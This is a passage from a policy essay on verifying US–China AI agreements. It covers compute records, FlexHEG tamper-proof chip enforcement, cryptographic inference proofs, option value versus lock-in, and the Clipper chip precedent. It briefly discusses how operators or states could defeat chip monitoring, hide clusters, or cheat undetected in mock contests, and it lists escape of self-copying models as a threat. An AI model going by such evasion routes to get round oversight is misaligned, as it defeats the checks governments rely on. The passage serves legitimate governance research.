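Inspectors could also apply a new rule to old work. Suppose that in 2029 the parties lower a threshold from 10^25 FLOP to 10^24. With a general record, inspectors could look for models trained in 2028 with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A counter that reported only whether a run had passed 10^25 could not identify them. The record would help only if the agreement had required each state to keep the underlying data, since the hashes alone do not contain it.

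A general record also reveals much more than a count of operations. A rival could learn roughly how busy the chips were from a yearly total, but a record of code and data contains a laboratory's methods, failed experiments and customers' requests. The record also costs more, because the state must store the data, and the inspectors need taps, secure rooms and trusted machines for rerunning samples. Counting operations is a much smaller job, even if making the counter secure is difficult.

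Cryptography may solve part of the secrecy problem. Lawfare describes methods that let one party run agreed code on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct, while revealing only the result. Inspectors could therefore check a detailed record without reading it. They would still need a reason to believe that the private data was the real record, which the taps and hashes are meant to provide.

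"No run above 10^25 FLOP" is a negative claim about every chip a state has, so even a perfect record of what one chip did cannot prove it. Harack and colleagues list the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the main challenges of AI verification. Inspectors can support such a claim only by accounting for nearly all of the state's computing capacity, including any it did not declare.

### Programmable guarantees step by step

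Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, is a proposal to attach to every AI chip a general tool that can enforce rules as well as check them. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) put the rules in software that the parties could replace, because it is difficult to predict which rules AI will eventually need.

1. The manufacturer puts the AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, which IFP, the Institute for Progress, calls the guarantee processor.
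2. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure. It can read, encrypt or block whatever goes in or out.
3. Its firmware contains the agreed rules, such as a limit on the FLOP in a training run or a ban on certain training data. It can also sign statements about what the chip did.
4. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and disables the AI chip permanently, for example by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.
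5. To change the rules, the parties write new firmware. The guarantee processor accepts it only if at least k of the n authorised parties have signed it.
6. The chip must install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or the guarantee processor stops it from working.
7. An owner who objects to the latest rules can return to a permanently approved basic version, which might do no more than limit how many chips can work together.

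An update can change the FLOP limit, the permitted training methods, the tests a large run must include and the interval between updates, but not the hardware, including the enclosure, the fuses and the circuits that check signatures. Engineers therefore have to decide during design which connections the guarantee processor can monitor, how quickly it can inspect the traffic and how much computing power it has for future rules. If a later rule required the processor to recognise new kinds of AI research, the original processor might be too slow.

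*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* lists a related idea among the alternatives to network taps: a small piece of silicon in the high-bandwidth memory that monitors memory traffic. It would miss inference chips that use ordinary phone memory instead. FlexHEG would be less affected by this change because it monitors the chip's outside connections, but every chipmaker would still need to include the link between the two processors.

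Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version would work, but unsure whether engineers could make it secure enough without making chips much more expensive or slower. They expected development to take several years. Their group was building a demonstration unit for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor, and did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. IFP recommends a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million (roughly the price of 1,000 H100s), to produce a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Chip companies would then have to turn it into a product.

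### Who controls the updates

The number of signatures required determines who can impose rules and who can block them. If k of n parties must sign an update, any k of them can approve it and any n − k + 1 can block it. If the United States and China are the only members and one signature is enough, either can impose any rule on every chip. If both must sign, each has a veto. With five members and three required signatures, the other three could outvote the United States and China, and probably neither government would accept that.

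If both countries must sign the firmware and it expires every three months, either country could stop all the chips, not just block changes, by refusing to sign the next version. Petrie and colleagues propose the permanently approved basic rules partly to prevent the signatories from using compulsory updates to impose ever more intrusive rules. The basic rules would also protect chip owners if a country refused to sign.

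But a permanent version cannot be adjusted for algorithmic progress. If it let up to 16 H100s work together without further restrictions, those chips could train more capable models every year as algorithms improved. The parties could not lower the limit without removing the protection that made the scheme acceptable. Owners who wanted to escape a stricter rule would also find the basic version more attractive every year.

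Governments could also turn the system on their own citizens, for instance by refusing licences to political opponents. Scher warns of political repression and the suppression of legitimate research if governments adopt strong monitoring without safeguards. To protect against secret abuse, FlexHEG's designs would be public, owners could compile each update themselves, and the device could not send information out without the owner's permission. These measures would help an owner discover a bad rule, though not necessarily avoid it.

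Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposal in which software would eventually let either the United States or China halt the work of chips in data centres at any time. Some critics called this a global panopticon. The post compares Plan A's rules with American regulation of medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections. The comparison is reasonable for registration and inspections but not for the halt switch, because no foreign government can stop American pharmacies from dispensing Xanax. The switch is also the part of the plan that most resembles what Beijing said it feared in Nvidia's H20.

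### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published the US-Chinese verification paper by Shih and colleagues. It describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches whose mechanisms vary in maturity. The contributors want the two countries to develop verification methods that both can trust, and to test them with public authorities and industry. Judging by their names, the approaches seem to rely respectively on people and institutions that supervise developers, technical proofs about particular computations, and checks on chips and data centres. If so, each depends on a different feature of how AI is built.

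Oversight through audits, interviews and record inspections depends very little on the type of chip or the amount of compute, and an auditor can ask about a new training method as easily as an old one. But this oversight depends on people knowing what their organisation is doing. As AI systems take over research, auditors will have to rely more on logs and on AI reviewers, whose reliability they will also have to check.

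Proofs depend on the details of the computation. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic unveiled on 2 November 2026, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing the proof takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much work on AI chips as running the model.

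Random sampling would make the extra computation manageable. If the state first recorded all its answers and inspectors then demanded proofs for one in every 10,000, the extra computation would be less than one per cent, even if proving an answer took 94 times as much computation as producing it. The proofs would also remove the need to trust a rival's chips, because the mathematics is the same whoever made the processor.

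The prototype has narrow limits, however. It works with a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that uses whole numbers, while developers normally run models with decimal numbers. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary answers matched the whole-number model's preferred words throughout. A state would therefore have to change how it serves its models or accept a looser check. FlashProve also needs about 39 minutes to prepare for each new set of weights. That is negligible for a model that serves customers for months, but not during reinforcement learning, when the weights change constantly. The software may also contain mistakes, and Anthropic does not promise that its paper, formal proofs and working code all describe the same system.

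Infrastructure checks depend on the physical scale of AI. They work well while dangerous work needs many chips, but efficiency gains and distributed training weaken them. They are also the tools closest to being ready for use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the US government could introduce in about a year to establish where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald focus on export controls but think the methods could also help monitor future agreements.

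Knowing where AI chips are and who is using them should stay useful for longer than knowing what they are used for. An inspector would want to know that a military laboratory is renting 5,000 chips, whether it is training a model or running one. Knowing whether chips are being used for training becomes less useful as training and inference become harder to separate.

### When better verification makes agreement harder

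War on the Rocks argues that progress on one part of verification can make another part worse, and that these effects feed back on one another. An inspector who wants more confidence asks for more detailed evidence. This exposes more of the inspected state's secrets, so the state limits what the inspector may see, which leaves some doubt. Better AI analysis reduces the doubt but also lets the inspector infer more secrets from the same evidence. Domestic opponents of the agreement use any remaining doubt to demand further access.

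General tools are a good test of this argument because they could add the most evidence, and in one respect they fit it closely. Suppose an honest developer speeds up its model with a secret method that makes a rerun fail. The developer could clear its name by explaining the method to the inspectors, but secure rooms and filtered links exist to protect such secrets. If it refused, the inspectors could not tell a trade secret from a violation. A power meter would seldom cause this dispute because its readings are too vague to support a serious accusation.

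A general record could also be used to answer questions that nobody has asked yet, so the inspected state would need control over what inspectors may ask later. The agreement could require both parties to sign every new question, as FlexHEG does for new rules. But a state exploiting a gap in the old rules could then refuse the question that would expose it, much as either party to New START could refuse limits on its new weapons.

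Other improvements avoid the problem. If inspectors rerun 900 pieces of work instead of 300, they are much more likely to find a violation, but they still learn only whether each piece passed or failed. The extra checks use more computing time and cause more false alarms, but they reveal hardly anything new about honest work.

FlexHEG also reduces how much a state must disclose to give others confidence that it is complying, because a chip that blocks forbidden work needs to report little. According to Petrie and colleagues, firmware updates would be nearly the only information that had to pass from a regulator to the chip. But the state would have to give other governments some control over its chips, which it might reasonably find worse than revealing its work.

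The argument is therefore right about some improvements but too pessimistic if applied to all of them. Its evidence is mostly historical, and no two rival states have yet used an AI verification system whose effects anyone could observe.

### Hidden clusters and an incomplete first version

None of the general tools helps with chips that inspectors do not know about. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge in verifying research restrictions, because a state could use them to run both experiments and the AI agents that plan them. FlexHEG would restrict chips in a secret building if the manufacturer had fitted them with the device, but not older chips that a state had stockpiled.

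*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of lessons for AI, recommends starting with an incomplete system that has the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly when governments want to. For the reference deal, the first version might use a registry and taps to answer only one question, such as whether a data centre is serving an approved model. The agreement could settle in advance how long states must keep their data, who may propose a new question and how soon the other side must respond. It could also let inspectors install spare taps on cables they do not yet need to monitor.

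The parties would also need a rule for what to do when a tool stops working before its replacement is ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools let the data centres reopen. Inspectors can confirm that a hall of chips has no power without knowing about algorithms, number formats or who made the chips, so at declared sites this check would still work after every change in the table.

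An agreement could use that check as its default. If a new chip or training method made a tool ineffective, the affected chips would stay off until both sides approved a replacement. Both governments would have a reason to keep the tools up to date. But the country with more of the affected chips would lose more, and its rival might be in no hurry to approve the replacement.

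## Building early: option value against lock-in

A government that wants verification tools ready for a future deal has to choose their design before it knows what the deal will contain or how developers will build AI by then. If it waits, it will choose with better information, but the tools may not be ready when negotiators need them. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, mostly for dams, mines and pollution.

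### What waiting is worth

Suppose a town can build a dam that will turn out to be worth either 60 or −40, with equal probability. Building it today is worth 10 on average. If the town waits a year, it will learn which value is correct. The delay reduces the good outcome from 60 to 50, but the town will then build only if the dam is worth building, so waiting is worth 25 on average. The town gains 15 by keeping the choice open, but only because it cannot undo the dam. If it could remove a bad dam at no cost, it would do better to build at once.

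In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher made this argument about natural areas that developers might destroy. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. In its account of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD uses the term quasi-option value for the information a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible step.

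Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in a 1994 book on investment. Pindyck had pointed out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that a firm usually cannot recover what it spends on a factory, but can often delay until it knows more about prices and costs. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is slightly broader than Arrow and Fisher's, because it includes the gain from putting off an expense even if the firm learns nothing by waiting.

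Arrow and Fisher assume that information arrives whether or not anybody builds, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". Some of what negotiators need to know about verification will arrive this way, such as how fast training efficiency improves and how many chips Huawei can make. But nobody will learn whether an operator can fool a network tap until somebody builds a tap and attacks it. Governments could learn a lot about questions like that from a small early project.

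### When waiting also does permanent damage

The town loses little by waiting, but waiting to stop pollution may allow permanent damage. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through a government's choice between ending emissions of a pollutant now and deciding in ten years. Ending them costs an unrecoverable $2 billion. Emissions are 300,000 tons a year, each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and 2% of the accumulated pollutant disappears naturally each year. At a discount rate of 4%, ending emissions now prevents $2.5 billion of harm, for a net gain of $0.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor ending emissions now.

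In ten years, however, the government will know whether the harm is $10 or $30 a ton, which are equally likely. If it is $10, ending emissions is not worth the cost. Waiting therefore saves an expected $1.330 billion, because it delays the expense and may avoid it altogether. It also causes an expected $1.243 billion of extra harm, so waiting is better by $87 million. If the pollutant disappears at only 1% a year, the extra harm rises to $1.492 billion and acting now is better by $162 million. The best choice depends on whether waiting saves more in irreversible spending than it adds in irreversible damage.

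More uncertainty favours waiting in this model. If the harm will be either $0 or $40 a ton, with the same average, waiting is better by about $0.5 billion. Waiting avoids an expense that turns out to be unnecessary, and the milder the harm, the worse that expense looks.

The economist Charles Sims reports that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect the best policy more than irreversible damage does, which supports caution about committing early. But Sims re-examines this result for cases where damage starts at a tipping point that policy could still avoid. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) describes a choice that depends on two thresholds, one environmental and one economic.

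Building verification tools early and waiting to build them can both cause irreversible losses. A government cannot recover the money it spends putting the wrong feature into millions of chips, and if a training method is published while it waits, it cannot make that method secret again.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented and show only how the choice works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that rival states will come to want a deal like the reference deal. A deal with a tool that fits the AI development of the time is worth 100, and a deal with a tool that does not fit costs 20, because the parties rely on checks that no longer measure the danger. If nobody wants a deal or no tool is ready, the result is zero. The value of a policy is then

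p × r × [100q − 20(1 − q)] − C,

where p is the chance that states want a deal, r is the chance that a tool is ready in time, q is the chance that it fits, and C is the cost of the policy.

| Policy | Chance ready (r) | Chance it fits (q) | Cost (C) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until states want a deal | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Fund research and pilots now | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Require a feature in all new chips now | 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 | −2.4 |

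For research, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.6 × (70 − 6) − 2 = 9.5. A tool designed late is likely to fit but unlikely to be ready, because development takes two years or more. A chip requirement has the opposite problem, because engineers have to settle the design long before anyone knows what the chip will have to check.

The results change as follows if one input changes and the rest stay the same.

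| Change | Wait | Research | Chip requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 9.5 | −2.4 |
| States are certain to want a deal | 17.6 | 36.4 | 15.2 |
| A deal with an ill-fitting tool costs 100 | 4.8 | 5.2 | −15.4 |
| Waiting gives a 40% chance of being ready | 10.6 | 9.5 | −2.4 |
| The chip feature has an 80% chance of fitting | 5.3 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| All the policies are free | 5.3 | 11.5 | 7.6 |

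The case for the chip requirement depends mainly on the chance that the feature will fit future AI development. The requirement is better than research only if that chance exceeds about 77%, and at 40% research would be better even if the requirement cost nothing. A higher chance of a deal strengthens the case for doing something, but it does not close the gap between the requirement and research. Research is better than waiting if the chance that states will want a deal is above roughly 10%.

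The case for research over waiting depends most on how quickly engineers could build a tool without earlier research. If governments that waited had a better than 36% chance of being ready, waiting would be the better policy. Research would also lose its advantage if the harm from a badly verified deal were slightly greater than the benefit of a good deal.

The example leaves out testing the chip feature before requiring it. Suppose a trial could reliably show whether the feature fits, but the delay cut the chance of being ready from 90% to 70%. If the feature fits, requiring it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 11. If it does not, the government drops the idea. The average value is 4.4 before paying for the trial, compared with −2.4 for requiring the feature immediately. Arrow and Fisher's logic therefore supports a trial, which is different from doing nothing.

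The example also assumes that no deal is possible without a tool. Waiting would look better if a deal could instead rely on shutting down data centres, which is a crude and costly alternative.

### The case for haste

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. Barnett describes 15 ways this could happen and grades how easily governments could reverse each. Several involve "catastrophically dangerous" models, meaning models that could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either.

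| Barnett's grade | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new approaches or inference scaling undermine training thresholds; a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model; such a model's weights get out; a model able to run and copy itself without human help gets out |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chip production; distributed training improves; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries or major powers go to war |
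| Reversible | Operators learn to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international verification; states will not enforce the rules |

The changes Barnett considers hardest to reverse all involve knowledge or finished models. A network tap or chip registry would not prevent any of them without a rule to enforce, and Barnett does not ask governments to halt AI development now. Early work on verification would help indirectly, by shortening the time between a decision to restrict AI and inspectors being able to check compliance. Algorithms would keep improving during that time, and somebody might train the model the restriction was meant to prevent.

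Barnett's main argument for acting early, instead of waiting for clearer signs, is that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a system's abilities before it is trained, or how to test whether a system could set off dangerous AI development on its own. Governments might recognise that point only after passing it.

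This is a good reply to anyone who would wait for unmistakable evidence of danger, but it gives much less guidance on which tools to build or how much to spend on them. Early commitments face the same uncertainty, since nobody can tell in advance when a verification standard will become too expensive to replace. Barnett works at MIRI and so is particularly interested in keeping a halt possible. The paper argues that the same monitoring would help governments slow or steer AI development, but concedes that it would matter less to a government relying on legal liability or company reports.

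Barnett also marks which of these developments could cause others. Barnett lists only the subversion of chip monitoring as a direct cause of states refusing verification, and this includes cases where states merely suspect that a rival can defeat the monitoring. A hurried tool that somebody publicly breaks could therefore reduce the chance of a deal. Barnett wants monitoring research to go beyond prototypes and produce mechanisms that can withstand attacks by states.

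### How an early choice becomes permanent

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1985 article. Typists learned the layout, offices bought the machines their typists could use, and manufacturers made what offices bought. David argued that this process kept QWERTY in place although a better layout existed. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that there was only weak evidence that the rival layout was better. Their criticism leaves open how often lock-in preserves a bad choice rather than just an old one.

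Brian Arthur, also an economist, published a general model in 1989. Buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, and each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose some buyers value technology A by d more than B, and each earlier adopter adds s to a technology's value. These buyers will still switch to B once its lead exceeds

d / s adopters.

If d is 10 and s is 0.1, everybody chooses B once its lead reaches 100, so the lead keeps growing. Chance events among the first buyers can decide which technology wins. Arthur's examples included the light-water reactor, which came to dominate American nuclear power after the navy developed it for submarines.

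A verification standard could spread in a similar way. Once inspectors have trained on one kind of signed report and data centres have bought equipment to produce it, a better method has to be good enough to justify retraining them and replacing the equipment. A treaty makes switching harder still, because both governments have to agree to the change. Hardware may be less of a problem than the keyboard comparison implies, since chipmakers introduce new generations every year or two, but the rules and the institutions that run them are likely to outlast the chips.

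Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, say that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. Their example is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required digital audio recorders to include a system that blocked copies of copies. Personal computers soon gave people another way to copy music, and Winter and Bullock describe the law as mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. The law closely parallels a required chip feature because it put a rule into one kind of machine just before users moved to another.

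Their other example is the cost threshold in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. The bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. A few months later, DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but Winter and Bullock's point still holds. Had the bill become law, the legislature would have needed to pass another one to change the threshold. An earlier draft had let a regulator define which models were covered, and the fixed threshold was probably meant to reassure start-ups that the law would not apply to them.

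The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily but does not know what to change. By the time the harm is clear, people and companies depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Collingridge advised choosing options whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to correct, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

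An ill-fitting verification tool can do harm even if the parties are free to replace it. A government that receives clean inspection reports may cut back its intelligence work or slow its own laboratories, and so end up more exposed than if it had signed no agreement. The worked example sets this harm at 20. The harm could be far greater if a cheater used the time to gain a lasting lead, and at 100 the advantage of research over waiting nearly disappears.

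Strong monitoring could also become a tool of political repression, as Scher warned. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock do not recommend broader emergency powers. They cite a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which they think the government punished the company over contract negotiations by abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. A chip feature that let officials block particular work would add to such powers.

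### The Clipper chip

The United States has tried before to put a government access feature into commercial chips. In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. Police with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves.

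1. Two telephones agreed on a temporary key and encrypted the call with it.
2. Each chip also sent a block of data containing the temporary key, locked with the chip's own secret key.
3. The receiving chip checked the block and refused to decrypt the call if the check failed.
4. Police who had both halves of the secret key could unlock the block, recover the temporary key and listen.

The cipher was secret, so the government invited a few outside experts to examine it. They reported in July 1993 that they had found no serious weakness. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found one elsewhere in the system. The check on the data block was 16 bits long, so a random block had one chance in 65,536 of passing. Blaze tested a related government device and calculated that a user could find a false block in about 42 minutes on average. The user could then encrypt messages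 with the government's cipher, and police would not be able to read them. The search was too slow for an ordinary phone call but practical for stored messages.

Few people outside the government bought Clipper devices. Free encryption software was already available, and American companies doubted that foreign customers would buy telephones that the U.S. government could tap. Within about three years, the administration effectively gave up on the chip.

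Clipper failed without locking anyone in, largely because buyers could refuse it. If Congress had required the chip in every telephone, the flaw Blaze found would have been built into millions of devices. The case supports testing hardware publicly, with experts trying to break it, before requiring it. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers cannot replace advanced chips with software, as people could with Clipper. One government also held all of Clipper's keys, while a treaty tool would need the trust of two rival governments, so a secret design would be even less likely to succeed.

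### Research now, mandates later

IFP takes a position between Barnett's and simply waiting. It is unsure whether governments will ever need to slow automated AI research, but thinks they should prepare. It proposes that any measure taken now target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. The measure should be cheap, or useful for other reasons, if the danger never appears, and should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives a shorter version, calling for preparation that is as targeted and "low-regret" as possible.

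Under this scheme, governments and companies would set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated research are too risky. If a developer crossed one, officials would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety research or to products. The details would stay open until then, preserving the option to slow research without using it yet. IFP warns that, without better verification tools, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it.

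IFP's verification programme starts from a very small field, with barely 50 people in the world working on technical verification by some optimistic counts. Equipment is also a limit, since a modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions.

- A consortium led jointly by industry and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would set goals and deadlines, hand out grants and provide shared test hardware.
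- Philanthropists would fund prizes for well-defined problems, such as cheaper cryptographic proofs. A similar competition in cryptography paid out more than $4 million and produced average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times.
- In a larger contest, teams would run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements, and win money for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.
- The consortium would build a pilot data centre in which every part of the system works together, and intelligence agencies would try to defeat it.
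- The defence research agency DARPA would pay for complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation for the underlying science.
- Intelligence agencies would learn to find and monitor foreign computing clusters without help from the other side, because a deal might come before the tools are ready.

The mock agreements are probably the most valuable part, because they would test the rules as well as the equipment. A team might be asked to prove that its cluster did only inference, or that it used reinforcement learning only to make a model safer. IFP accepts that the second claim may be impossible to verify even in principle. If so, it is better to find out in a contest than during negotiations. IFP also admits that no contest would reproduce the skill of a hostile intelligence service.

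China might still reject a tool produced by a purely American programme. IFP acknowledges that US government involvement might make other countries trust the technology less, but thinks speed matters more. The seismologists who prepared for the test ban took longer and worked across both Cold War blocs, which gave the resulting system credibility on each side. IFP's diplomatic proposals would reduce the problem. It wants American officials to use the new AI dialogue with China to discuss which verification tools each country would use and whether the two governments or a third party should do the auditing. It also wants to involve countries with national AI institutes, partly because American and Chinese developers use many chips abroad.

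IFP's plan also recommends tighter export controls, which IFP thinks could help extend the American lead over China from about eight months to more than two years. It argues that a longer lead would provide time and bargaining power. But Salib expects Beijing to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second, so widening the gap may also lower the chance that the verification tools are ever used. The worked example multiplies the benefit of every policy by that chance.

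Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate AI, while avoiding heavy regulation for now. They reason that if AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a measure with a 5% chance of helping is worth the money. They count only harm to innovation as a serious objection. The worked example still favours research on that assumption. If every policy is free, research is worth 11.5 and the chip requirement 7.6, because a free tool may still not fit future AI.

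Their list of measures contains no verification hardware. They would fund expert staff, tests of AI models and security standards, and would require companies to report on their models and submit to audits. They also favour rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. They think a treaty prohibiting frontier AI development has no realistic chance in the near future, and would oppose one anyway. Some of their proposals would still help verify a treaty, especially whistleblower protection and officials who understand AI.

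Amodo uses "radical optionality" differently. It wants many teams to build competing systems, each designed to check specific claims, so that governments do not depend on one plan. If three designs each had an independent 40% chance of fitting, there would be a 78% chance that at least one fitted, just above the level at which the chip requirement beat research. The real gain would be smaller, because one change, such as automated AI research, could make all three obsolete. Somebody would also have to recognise which design fitted. Amodo asks governments and companies to decide which claims matter most.

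| Position | Fund | Require now | Leave alone for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Chip monitoring that can resist attacks by states | Location checks in new chips; reports on AI capabilities, incidents and chip stocks | Training and use of current models |
| IFP | Test hardware, prizes, a pilot data centre and research programmes | Location checks on exported chips; publication of safety frameworks; incident reports | The pace of research, unless it crosses an agreed threshold |
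| Winter and Bullock | Government experts, model tests and security standards | Company reports, then audits; whistleblower protection | Model development and broader emergency powers |
| Amodo | Several competing verification systems | Nothing specific | The choice of claims to verify, which it leaves to governments and companies |

The sharpest disagreement is over requirements for chips. Barnett wants governments to require that new chips prove their location before they can work, and to steer small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres. This would make chips easier to count but concentrate them in fewer companies, which is in tension with IFP's aim of avoiding concentrated power. IFP supports the narrower Chip Security Act, which does not require a new hardware feature.

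A narrow requirement is easier to defend partly because it costs less. If the chip requirement in the worked example cost 2 instead of 10, it would be worth 5.6, slightly more than waiting but still less than research. A government could also withdraw a software check within months, whereas a chip that refuses to run without permission would keep that feature for as long as it was in use.
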